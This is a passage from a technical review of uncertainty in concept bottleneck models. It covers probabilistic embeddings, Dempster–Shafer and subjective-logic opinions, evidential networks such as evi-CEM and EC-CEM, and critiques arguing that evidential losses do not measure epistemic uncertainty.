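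The concept embedding model is about four percentage points more accurate at identifying bird species. Kim and colleagues attribute this to joint training, which lets its concept vectors carry information beyond whether the concept is present. This information helps identify the bird but makes the vectors harder to interpret as representations of a concept.

Later comparisons are more mixed. In *EQ-CBM*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) retrained the models with a larger image network. ProbCBM again beat the ordinary model on CUB (76.3% against 74.2%) but did worse on AwA2 (92.5% against 95.1%). *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that ProbCBM did significantly worse than the strongest models in intervention tests when the listed concepts were not enough to determine the final label.

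### Why an unfamiliar image may get a small region

The museum specimen in the drawer is a harder case than hidden legs, because training doesn't determine the region a probabilistic model gives it, just as it doesn't determine an ordinary model's score. Oh and colleagues designed their regions to measure aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty from occlusion or blur, and contrasted them with MC dropout, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

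*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) tested this distinction by training networks on one set of scenes and applying them to another. In a network that estimated distances, the learned aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.485 on familiar scenes to 0.461 on unfamiliar indoor ones, while the epistemic variance, estimated with MC dropout, rose from 2.78 to 4.87. The paper concludes that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data.

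Its results for classification are less clear. When a network trained on road scenes labelled the pixels of indoor scenes, its aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, but its epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold. Predicting concepts is also classification, so ProbCBM's variance might well increase for some unfamiliar birds.

In other probabilistic embeddings, the variance does change for unfamiliar images. In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025), a model trained on small photographs of objects and animals produced much wider distributions for pictures of house numbers. *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found that embedding variance could detect unfamiliar images at least as well as some methods that use class labels.

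The size of a region may not be the best signal for detecting unfamiliar images. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018) used the KL divergence of each image's distribution, which depends on the distribution's position as well as its size. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, this measure ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 92.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the entropy of the same model's predictions. ProbCBM could calculate a similar value for each concept, but its reported uncertainty uses only the variances.

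*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) gives mathematical support for probabilistic embeddings by proving the result in its title for a loss that compares matching and non-matching images. The proof does not carry over directly to ProbCBM, whose loss is based on concept labels. It also concerns ambiguous inputs, and the specimen's legs are not ambiguous.

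### Energy-based and quantized variants

Later models change how a network represents concepts, often for reasons other than uncertainty. *V-CEM* (2025) gives each concept one Gaussian for "present" and another for "absent". It aims to make interventions more effective. A correction replaces the image's own concept vector with the centre of the correct Gaussian.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the concepts and the final label together. Their networks calculate an "energy" for each combination of image, concepts and label, with lower values for more plausible combinations. The system then predicts by searching for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. If a person corrects "yellow breast", related concepts such as "yellow belly" can change too. The model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 71.3% of bird photographs, compared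 with 39.6% for a concept embedding model.

These links between concepts can make it harder to tell what the model has observed. If the breast is visible and the belly is not, the model can infer a yellow belly from the yellow breast. It then rounds each concept to yes or no, so its final answer does not show which part was visible. Xu and colleagues leave uncertainty estimation to future work.

*EQ-CBM* combines energies with quantization, which means choosing from a fixed set of vectors. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent". The network samples a vector from the image's Gaussian and calculates how well it matches each of the two. These match values determine the concept score and which fixed vector the task predictor receives. The task predictor therefore receives the same vector for hidden legs and visibly red legs if the model chooses "absent" for both.

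Kim, Ahn and colleagues also report an uncertainty for each concept, and in their examples it is high for a gull's hidden tail and shaded belly. Their formula, however, depends only on the difference between the two match values, which also determines the score s. With r = √(s(1 − s)), it simplifies to

u = r/(1 − r).

The uncertainty is 1 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.16 at a score of 0.02, whether the legs are hidden or visible.

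## Evidential scores: belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass

Evidential models separately compute the evidence for and against each concept, then derive its probability from both. If there is little evidence either way, most of the model's belief stays uncommitted. The model can then give different outputs for hidden legs and visibly red legs, even when their probabilities match. These models use Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed into a general theory of evidence.

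### Mass on "present", "absent" and "either"

A yes-or-no concept has two possible answers, which form the frame Θ = {present, absent}. A mass function m divides a total of 1 among {present}, {absent} and Θ itself. *Evidential Machine Learning* (Denœux, 2026) defines the mass on a set as the probability that the evidence establishes only that the answer is in that set. Mass on Θ therefore supports neither answer, and putting all the mass there means "I do not know".

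The belief in "present" is the mass on {present}. The plausibility of "present" also includes the mass on Θ, because nothing in the evidence rules it out:

Bel(present) = m({present}),

Pl(present) = m({present}) + m(Θ) = 1 − Bel(absent).

With masses of 0.2 on "present", 0.1 on "absent" and 0.7 on Θ, the belief in "present" is 0.2 and its plausibility is 0.9. An ordinary probability distribution assigns no mass to Θ, so belief and plausibility are equal.

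Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence. In a dimmer version of the evening photograph, the evidence from the lit leg might give a mass of 0.6 to "present" and leave 0.4 uncommitted, while the evidence from the shaded leg gives 0.5 to "absent" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The rule multiplies each mass from one leg by each mass from the other.

| | Shaded leg: absent (0.5) | Shaded leg: uncommitted (0.5) |
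|---|---|---|
| Lit leg: present (0.6) | 0.30, contradictory | 0.30, present |
| Lit leg: uncommitted (0.4) | 0.20, absent | 0.20, uncommitted |

The contradictory product, 0.30, is the degree of conflict. The rule discards it and divides the other three products by the remaining 0.70. This gives about 0.43 on "present", 0.29 on "absent" and 0.29 uncommitted, so the belief in buff legs is 0.43 and their plausibility is 0.71.

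The rule is valid only for independent evidence. Counting the same glimpse of the lit leg twice would raise its mass from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 without any new evidence. Observations of two legs in the same orange light are not fully independent either, since the light could distort both colours.

The theory also includes discounting, which weakens evidence from an unreliable source. If a source is reliable with probability 0.3, discounting multiplies its masses by 0.3 and moves the rest to Θ. If a network puts 0.9 on "buff legs" for the museum specimen, this reduces the belief to 0.27 and leaves at least 0.7 uncommitted. This would be the right response to an unfamiliar image, but the source's reliability has to be determined separately.

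### The masses behind an ordinary score

An ordinary classifier already combines evidence in a similar way, as Denœux (2018) showed in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*. The last layer adds up contributions from many features, some for the concept and some against it. If w⁺ is the total weight of evidence for the concept and w⁻ the total against it, Dempster's rule leads to the usual score:

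score = σ(w⁺ − w⁻).

Evidence with weight w commits a mass of 1 − e^(−w). In the original evening photograph, each leg favours its colour by ten to one, giving a weight of ln 10 and a mass of 0.9. Combining the two legs gives a conflict of 0.81 and masses of about 0.47 on "present", 0.47 on "absent" and 0.05 on Θ. For the bird in the grass, all the mass is on Θ. The score depends only on the difference between the weights, so it is 0.5 for both birds.

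These masses cannot be uniquely recovered from an existing model, because training does not determine them. Each feature's contribution includes a constant, and training fixes only the sum of these constants. Dividing the sum among the features differently changes the masses but not the scores. A general principle in the theory is to choose the mass function that commits to the least, which settles the choice by convention.

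Rare concepts cause a further problem, because the sum of the constants also reflects the base rate. If one bird in twenty has buff legs and the features add no other information, the score should be 0.05. To produce that score, the model has to put a mass of about 0.95 on "absent". Legs that nobody could see would then look like strong evidence of absence, only because buff legs are rare.

### Opinions keep the base rate separate

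Subjective logic, a framework by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, avoids this by treating the base rate as a separate number. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an early account of it, introduces the term "opinion" for a person's belief about a statement. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, writes an opinion on a yes-or-no question as (b, d, u, a). Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty mass u sum to 1 and correspond to the masses on "present", "absent" and Θ. The base rate a determines how much of the uncertainty mass counts towards the probability:

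p = b + a·u.

For example, a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2, an uncertainty mass u of 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 give a probability of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. An opinion is an ordinary probability when u = 0, and when u = 1 it contains no evidence, so its probability is the base rate.

Each opinion also matches a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of an unknown proportion. With parameters α and β, its height at a proportion x is proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1). Higher parameters make the curve narrower, and its mean is α/(α + β). If r is the amount of evidence for the concept and s the amount against it, the parameters are

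α = r + 2a, β = s + 2(1 − a),

and the total S = α + β equals r + s + 2. The opinion is then

b = r/S, d = s/S, u = 2/S.

The 2 in these formulas is the weight of the base rate, measured in units of evidence. Jøsang chose it so that, with no evidence and a base rate of one half, the curve is flat and every proportion is equally likely. With a much larger weight, new evidence would change the opinion too slowly.

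The table shows four opinions. The first has no evidence (S = 2), and the others have 18 units of evidence (S = 20).

| Evidence | For, against | b | d | u | Probability if a = 0.5 | Probability if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Strong, all against | 0, 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Strong, evenly divided | 9, 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
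| Strong, mostly against | 0.9, 17.1 | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.05 |

With a base rate of 0.05, the probability is 0.05 both when there is no evidence and when there are 0.9 units of evidence for the concept and 17.1 against it. The uncertainty mass distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

Jøsang uses tuberculosis as an example of a rare condition. Because the base rate is low, a doctor with almost no evidence can say that a patient is probably not infected, but needs more evidence to say that the patient probably is.

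In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) use "vacuity" for ignorance, which u represents, and "dissonance" for conflict. For a yes-or-no concept, a simple measure of conflict is twice the smaller of b and d. It is 0.9 for the evenly divided evidence in the table, 0.09 for the mostly negative evidence and 0 in the other two rows. The paper's examples of vacuity include a faulty sensor and limited prior knowledge, so u would be high both when the legs are hidden and when the specimen is unfamiliar.

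Subjective logic and Bayes' rule treat conflicting evidence somewhat differently. With a base rate of 0.05, the evenly divided evidence in the table gives a probability of 0.455 in subjective logic, while two opposing ten-to-one clues leave the probability at 0.05 under Bayes' rule. The Beta distribution treats evidence as a sample, so nine units for and nine against are like finding 18 similar birds, nine with buff legs and nine without, which suggests that about half of such birds have them. Under Bayes' rule, the two opposing clues are about a single bird's legs, and they cancel out. An evidential network has to represent both situations with the same two numbers.

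### Training a network to output evidence

A neural network cannot look up how many similar birds it has seen, so it has to estimate the evidence from the image. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained networks to do this. They replaced the last step, which usually converts outputs to probabilities, with a function such as ReLU, which sets negative outputs to 0. They treated the results as evidence for each of K classes and added 1 to each to get the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. The uncertainty mass is u = K/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one of them and none for the others, S is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and u is 0.2.

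They illustrated the method by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at rotations of 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, often with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply starting at about 50 degrees.

The training labels give the correct class but not the amount of evidence in the image, so the amount the network predicts depends heavily on the loss. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the evidence to shrink towards zero for any image that the network could not classify correctly, so they added a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes. They phased the penalty in over the first ten passes through the training data to keep the network from settling on near-zero evidence before it had learned anything.

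Another design handles unfamiliar images through the network's structure. Denœux describes networks that compare an image with learned reference points, called prototypes, which each supply less evidence the further away the image is. If a prototype can commit at most 0.9 of its mass and its influence falls as e^(−distance²), it leaves about 0.30 uncommitted at a distance of 0.5 and about 0.98 at a distance of 2. An image far from every prototype therefore keeps nearly all its mass on Θ. However, a deep network calculates these distances from learned features, and an unfamiliar image's features can still fall near a prototype.

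In one application, a prototype layer helped a standard network outline lymphoma in scans of 173 patients. Overlap with hand-drawn outlines rose from 0.753 to 0.846 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain in accuracy is large, but it does not show whether the uncommitted mass is high in the right places. The concept models below use the ReLU design.

### Evidence for skin concepts

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, applied evidential learning to concepts in photographs of skin, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion". Their model, evi-CEM, keeps the two vectors of a concept embedding model, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". Two small layers use both vectors to compute

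α = ReLU(W₁[c⁺, c⁻] + b₁) + 1,

β = ReLU(W₂[c⁺, c⁻] + b₂) + 1,

where the W's and b's are learned weights and constants. The evidence for the concept is α − 1, the evidence against it is β − 1, and the uncertainty mass is u = 2/(α + β). The task predictor receives the mixture

c = α/(α + β) · c⁺ + β/(α + β) · c⁻.

The two mixing weights are each one half when there is no evidence and also when the evidence is evenly divided. A later section covers how this affects the final prediction.

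Adding 1 to both sides fixes the base rate at one half for every concept. Because α is at least 1, the uncertainty mass u can be at most twice the concept score α/(α + β). A score of 0.05, for example, allows an uncertainty mass of at most 0.1. The model therefore cannot represent a rare concept about which it has no evidence, which is the case with a base rate of 0.05 and u = 1 in the table of opinions. If it learns to give hidden legs a low score because their colour is rare, it must also report a large amount of evidence.

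#### How the loss sets the amount of evidence

For a concept labelled "present", the loss is

L = [ψ(α + β) − ψ(α)] + [ln β + 1/β − 1].

For large numbers, the digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the first bracket is close to the ordinary loss, the negative logarithm of the score. The second bracket penalises evidence for the wrong answer. The penalty is 0 when there is no such evidence (β = 1) and increases with β. For a concept labelled "absent", α and β swap places.

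| Evidence in the output | α, β | Loss if the label is "present" | Loss if the label is "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, all for | 19, 1 | 0.05 | 5.54 |
| None | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong, evenly divided | 10, 10 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Strong evidence for the wrong answer produces more than five times the loss of no evidence, which discourages overconfidence. But evenly divided evidence produces about twice the loss of no evidence, whichever label is correct, so training also discourages the model from outputting strongly conflicting evidence. The next section describes the effect on u.

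Gao and colleagues' final formula applies the penalty to evidence for the wrong answer, but one step of their supplementary derivation applies it to evidence for the correct answer. In that case, the loss for even the clearest image would be lowest at a single unit of evidence, where u is still two-thirds.

The first bracket may also cause trouble. Sensoy and colleagues found that the same kind of term produced excessively high belief and less stable results than a loss based on squared errors, which they chose for their own model.

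#### Better concepts, similar diagnoses

Gao and colleagues used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,523 clinical photographs, and classified each as malignant, benign or non-neoplastic (not a growth). SkinCon provides concept labels for 3,218 of them. The researchers kept the 22 concepts that appear in at least 50 images and used 60% of the labelled images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained each model three times.

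The table gives average results in percent. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 50%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the model finds.

| Model | Concept AUC | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Diagnosis AUC | Diagnosis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
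| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 69.15 | 78.42 | 54.46 | 76.37 | 56.79 |
| Concept embedding model | 71.00 | 78.96 | 54.95 | 78.63 | 58.02 |
| ProbCBM | 74.60 | 88.49 | 57.01 | 73.00 | 54.03 |
| evi-CEM | 80.45 | 90.33 | 64.99 | 77.33 | 58.55 |

Evi-CEM was clearly the best at predicting concepts. Its concept AUC was almost six points above ProbCBM's and more than nine above the concept embedding model's, with all standard deviations below one point. For diagnosis, it was roughly level with the concept embedding model, as their AUCs differed by 1.3 points, about the size of evi-CEM's standard deviation.

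Concept accuracy is the least informative of these measures. If a concept appears in 50 of 3,218 images, a model that always answers "absent" is right more than 98% of the time. The improvements in AUC and F1 are stronger evidence that evi-CEM recognises the concepts better.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Gao and colleagues attribute it to better calibration, but they do not report a calibration measure, and calibration alone cannot explain a higher AUC. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, so adjusting the scores without changing their order does not affect it. The new loss may help the network learn better features. The comparison also covers only one dataset, as a reviewer pointed out, and does not test whether u is high for concepts that are difficult to see. Gao and colleagues did use u to choose which concepts a person should correct, and a later section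 covers that experiment.

### Finding concepts that another model labels badly

Expert concept labels are expensive, and 13,305 of the Fitzpatrick17k images have none, so Gao and colleagues generated labels with MONET. MONET is a vision-language model trained on skin images and medical literature, and it represents images and text in the same space.

To label an image for "scale", they compared its similarity to descriptions of scale with its similarity to a neutral reference description. The label is σ((similarity to the concept − similarity to the reference)/0.01), averaged over several wordings. Dividing by 0.01 makes the label very sensitive to small differences in similarity, so a difference of 0.01 gives a label of 0.73 and a difference of 0.03 gives 0.95.

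The researchers first trained evi-CEM's concept layer on these labels. They then selected the concepts with an uncertainty mass of at least 0.6, meaning at most 1.33 units of evidence in total. They took high uncertainty as a sign that MONET had not learned a concept properly.

For each selected concept, they collected 50 images with it and 50 without it and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier placed an image on the "absent" side, they changed MONET's label to 0; otherwise they kept it. They then trained the full model on the corrected labels. This procedure can remove a concept that MONET wrongly labeled as present, but it cannot add one that MONET missed.

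The correction raised concept AUC from 72.94% to 78.55% and concept F1 from 56.44% to 58.98%. Diagnosis AUC rose only from 89.44% to 90.11%, less than one standard deviation. Two concept embedding models that used standard methods for noisy labels had concept AUCs of about 73.8%, slightly higher than evi-CEM's before the correction, so evi-CEM's advantage over them came from the correction.

That correction used up to 100 extra expert-labelled images per selected concept, which would probably help whichever concepts were selected. The researchers did not compare their selection with a random one, so the experiment does not show how well u identifies bad labels.

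High uncertainty is also unlikely to reveal consistent labelling errors. If MONET consistently labels dried cream as "scale", the network can learn the same mistake from ample evidence, and u will be low. Labels that vary in ways the network cannot predict from the image provide little usable evidence, so u should be high in that case.

### Linking concepts without mixing their evidence

Evi-CEM calculates the evidence for each concept separately, although many concepts occur together. *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* (Qiu, Yue and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces EC-CEM, which gives each concept its own Beta distribution and links the concepts by joining these distributions with a Gaussian copula.

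A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each one varies. To draw a set of concept probabilities, a Gaussian copula first draws one normally distributed number per concept, with the correlations between them given by a matrix R. It then converts each number to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the concept's Beta distribution. If R gives "grey breast" and "grey belly" a strong positive correlation, a high value for one usually comes with a high value for the other. The two Beta distributions don't change, so each concept's u still depends only on its own α and β.

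Other models link concepts without this separation. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) draws the logits of all concepts from one joint normal distribution, whose covariance matrix contains both the spread of each concept and the links between them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds hidden classes to a concept embedding model, so that correcting one concept changes the estimated class, which in turn changes the probabilities of the other concepts. The hidden classes improved concept accuracy and calibration on CUB and two collections of everyday images, but the model still gives only one probability per concept, with no measure of the evidence behind it.

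Ideally, for the bird in the grass, the Beta distribution for "black legs" would show that the model has no direct evidence about the legs, and R would show that birds with this kind of breast usually have black legs. A reader could then see both the guess and the lack of observation behind it. The design allows this separation, but training does not enforce it. The network computes α and β from the whole image, so it can count the plumage as evidence about the legs before the copula has any effect.

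An example from Qiu and colleagues suggests that this may happen. An independent model's scores were 0.95 for a grey breast, 0.05 for black legs and 0.44 for a mainly grey body, while EC-CEM's were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.84. A copula does not change the mean of any concept's Beta distribution, so the higher scores for the legs and body must come either from training the parts together, which can put correlations into α and β, or from a further step that updates some concepts using the values of others.

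The training objective rewards correct concepts and a correct final label, and includes a penalty that pulls R towards independence and every Beta distribution towards a flat one. Unlike evi-CEM's penalty, this one applies to evidence for the correct answer as well as the wrong one. If the concept terms had equal weight and the final label had no influence, the best output for a plainly visible concept would be one unit of evidence and a u of two-thirds. The final label and any extra weights would change this value, but a given u need not mean the same thing in EC-CEM as in evi-CEM.

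Qiu and colleagues compared EC-CEM with AR-CBM, an earlier model that predicts concepts in sequence, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. As concepts became sparser, EC-CEM's lead on CUB grew from 3.08% to 57.24%. On the animal photographs of AwA2, it started at 2.6% and reached 31.96%. These results support their claim that links between concepts help most when concept information is scarce. They are much weaker evidence about uncertainty, because a model can do well on CUB's usual species-level labels without indicating which parts were hidden.

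## Does the evidential uncertainty mass measure ignorance?

The uncertainty mass u is supposed to show how little evidence a model has about a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen et al., 2024) reports that most discussions treat the uncertainty from the standard evidential method as epistemic. If so, u should shrink as the model trains on more examples and be low when the evidence is ample but divided. Several researchers have argued that the usual training cannot make u behave this way because the labels lack the necessary information.

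### One label per image

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish the label, the probability of the label, and the learner's confidence about that probability. Labels are enough to learn the probability, because an ordinary loss is lowest when the score matches the share of look-alike photographs that have the label. They are not enough to learn the confidence in the same way, because that would require a sample of different true probabilities for the same photograph, and each photograph has only one.

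Confidence depends on how much the learner has seen. A learner who starts with a flat Beta distribution adds one unit of evidence for each of n look-alike photographs, so the uncertainty mass is u = 2/(n + 2). This is 0.1 after 18 photographs and 0.002 after 998, whatever the mix of labels. An evidential network has no such count. Its loss compares one output with one label at a time, and a single label is compatible with any amount of evidence.

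### Why the loss alone favours unlimited evidence

Many evidential losses take an ordinary loss and average it over the Beta distribution that the network outputs. For a concept labelled "present", the average of the usual logarithmic loss is ψ(α + β) − ψ(α), where ψ is the digamma function. The logarithmic loss is convex (its graph curves upwards), so by Jensen's inequality its average over the distribution is never lower than its value at the mean. A network can therefore reduce its loss by keeping the mean fixed and narrowing the distribution, which means outputting more evidence.

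Suppose that a concept is present in exactly half of a group of images that the network cannot tell apart. With no evidence (α = β = 1), the average loss is 1.00. With nine units of evidence on each side it is 0.72, and with unlimited evidence it approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss therefore rewards complete certainty about the proportion, even if the network has seen only a handful of examples.

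Bengs and colleagues proved that without a penalty on evidence, the best output is a single point with no spread, whatever the sample size. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended this result beyond classification to measurements and counts. It also proposed judging the spread against how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained many times, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size. An evidential network meets this standard if its spread after a single training run is about the same as that variation.

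They tested this on simulated data with two possible labels, where they could draw as many datasets as they liked. They trained 100 ordinary networks at each of three dataset sizes, from 100 to 1,000 examples. Without a penalty, an evidential network's predicted variation was far too small, and its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty widened the predicted range, but it still differed substantially from the true one, especially where there were no training examples. Varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.5 did not clearly change the mismatch.

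### How the penalty sets the amount

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated what a large family of penalised losses teaches a network. The penalty in this family pulls the whole output towards a flat distribution, with a weight λ. For a yes-or-no concept that is present in a share q of look-alike images, the best output is

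α = 1 + q/λ, β = 1 + (1 − q)/λ.

The two parameters add up to 2 + 1/λ, so u = 2/(2 + 1/λ), which doesn't depend on the number of training images or on q. For every image like those in the training set, whether the legs are hidden or visible, u is two-thirds when λ = 1 and 0.02 when λ = 0.01. Jürgens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route and describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

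When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on growing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

The earlier results on penalised losses are less secure. Shen and colleagues found that two proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly took the entropy of a single point to be 0 instead of minus infinity. After the correction, one theorem fails and the other holds in a stronger form.

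The simulation in Bengs and colleagues doesn't quite match their argument either. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of 1, the entropy of the output fell from 9.6 to 3.2 bits as the number of tosses grew from 10 to 100,000, so the uncertainty did shrink with more data. The entropy was also the same, 8.19 bits, for 100 tosses with a weight of 1 and for 1,000 tosses with a weight of 10. We would expect this if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset, whereas the losses they criticize count it once per example. The case against those losses therefore rests mainly on the later calculation and the experiments with real data.

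### What the loss of evi-CEM teaches

The formula does not cover evi-CEM, the evidential model for skin concepts, because its loss penalises only evidence for the wrong answer. The same kind of calculation is still possible. For a concept present in exactly half of the look-alike images, the best output has α = β by symmetry. Writing t for their common value, the expected loss is

ψ(2t) − ψ(t) + ln t + 1/t − 1.

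The first two terms fall as t grows, but by no more than 0.31 in total. The remaining terms are the penalty, which grows without limit. The loss is 1.00 at t = 1, reaches its minimum of 0.95 at about t = 1.33, and rises to 2.12 at t = 10. Since u = 2/(2t), the best value of u is about 0.75. The number of training images does not appear in the formula, so a million more photographs would leave u at about 0.75. Someone counting those photographs, however, would be almost certain that the proportion was one half.

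A concept that is always present gives the opposite result. The best β is 1, which makes the penalty zero, and the loss reduces to 1/α. The network can keep lowering the loss by raising α, so u tends to 0.

The table gives the best output for several mixtures of labels. For shares below one half, α and β swap places.

| Look-alike images labelled "present" | α | β | Concept score | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
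| 100% | unlimited | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% | 50.2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 10.2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In this model, u measures how much the labels of similar images disagree. When disagreement is rare, u is about four times the share of minority labels. If annotators mislabel one image in ten at random, u rises to 0.32, even if every image shows the concept clearly and the training set is very large. Label noise then looks like missing evidence. The penalty also distorts the score, which is 0.84 when the true share is 0.90.

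For the bird in the grass, whose legs are hidden, u is 0.75 if half of all birds have buff legs and the picture offers no other clue, which seems reasonable. The bird in the evening sun also gets 0.75 if the labels of similar-looking birds are evenly divided, even though its legs offer plenty of evidence. If only one bird in twenty has buff legs, u for the hidden legs falls to 0.18. If labels are assigned by species and the species is recognisable, u can approach 0 even when the legs are hidden.

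These figures describe a perfectly trained network, and a real one will deviate from them. The diagnosis loss is unlikely to be a major reason, because the task predictor uses only the ratio of α to β, so the loss doesn't directly affect their sum. The weight of the penalty matters much more. For the evenly divided concept, reducing the weight to a tenth would lower u from 0.75 to about 0.26, and reducing it to a hundredth would lower u to about 0.04.

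The calculation also suggests why u helped Gao and colleagues select concepts that the vision-language model MONET labelled poorly. Their threshold of 0.6 corresponds to an average label between about 0.25 and 0.75. MONET's labels are numbers between 0 and 1, so a label near 0.5 produces a high u even if all similar images have the same label. A simpler check for labels near 0.5 might have found many of the same concepts.

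### Attempts to repair the method

Some supporters of evidential learning agree that the standard losses are flawed and have changed them. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) removes both the part of the loss that rewards a narrow distribution and the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, leaving only the squared difference between the label and the mean of the distribution. Its method also lets developers adjust the base rate's weight, which the standard method fixes at the number of classes.

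They object to the penalty because evidence for a wrong class is sometimes legitimate, as when a badly written 3 looks somewhat like an 8. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard method's penalty cut the average evidence for wrong classes from 49 units to 1.7. For concepts, this is the evidence that would reveal conflict. The revised method scored 85.5% at detecting images from other datasets, compared with 82.3% for the standard method with its penalty and 84.5% without it. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty can help when test images are noisy.

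The revised loss no longer favours a particular amount of evidence, but it adds no information about the right amount. For a concept present half the time, every output with α = β has a mean of 0.5 and therefore the same loss, so u could be anything from nearly 0 to 1. Jürgens and colleagues proved that losses that use only the mean prediction do not determine a unique answer. In their simulation, repeated training on the same data with such a loss and no penalty gave widely varying parameters. The value of u would then depend on the network's design and training rather than on the labels.

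Some networks are designed to restore the missing count. They estimate how densely the training images of each class surround a new image in a space of learned features, then multiply this density by the number of images in the class. As in the prototype networks described earlier, an image far from all the training images gets little evidence by design. The specimen in the drawer should therefore get little evidence, provided that its features fall far from those of live birds. However, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage for density-based evidence on real images, and reported that density models can perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

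Even a perfect density estimate would not solve the problem of hidden legs, because density measures how familiar an image is, not whether the concept is visible in it. Birds standing in grass are common in photographs, so an image of one may have many close neighbours in the training set. The network would then output high evidence about leg colour, even though none of those photographs show the legs.

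A more modest defence is that many uses need only a ranking. Finding unfamiliar images, for example, only requires that u tends to be higher for them than for familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains the method's good results. But u can rank images usefully without being meaningful as an amount, as figures from Chen and colleagues show. Without the penalty, the standard method gave images from other datasets an average of 471 units of evidence, compared with about 1,170 for familiar test images. That difference is useful for sorting, but with ten classes, 471 units correspond to a u of about 0.02, which taken literally would mean that the unfamiliar images were very familiar to the model.

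Shen and colleagues describe evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar images rather than measures of uncertainty. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a smaller penalty weight always improved detection. A smaller weight trains the network toward a larger total on familiar images, which probably makes a shortfall on unfamiliar ones easier to detect. This supports using u to flag a whole image, such as the drawer photograph, more than it supports using u to compare concepts within a familiar image.

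Researchers still dispute whether any loss could do better. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no loss seems to reward honest reporting of epistemic uncertainty the way ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities. Shen and colleagues reply that the argument covers only losses of a particular form. If developers can first construct a suitable distribution over probabilities, they can train a network to match it directly.

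Their own method does this by training several models on different random subsets of the data and recording how far their predictions differ. A single network then learns to reproduce that spread. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should, and it was among the best methods at detecting both unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. Training the extra models takes more compute. The method measures disagreement due to limited data, so its uncertainty about hidden legs may be zero if all the models have learned the same base rate.

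Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, repeat the objection that many evidential losses do not reduce epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate. They recommend intervals and sets of probabilities instead. Such models outperformed ordinary, Bayesian and ensemble models on CIFAR-10, but the comparison included no evidential models, so it provides no direct evidence against them.

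### Finding wrong concept labels in skin photographs

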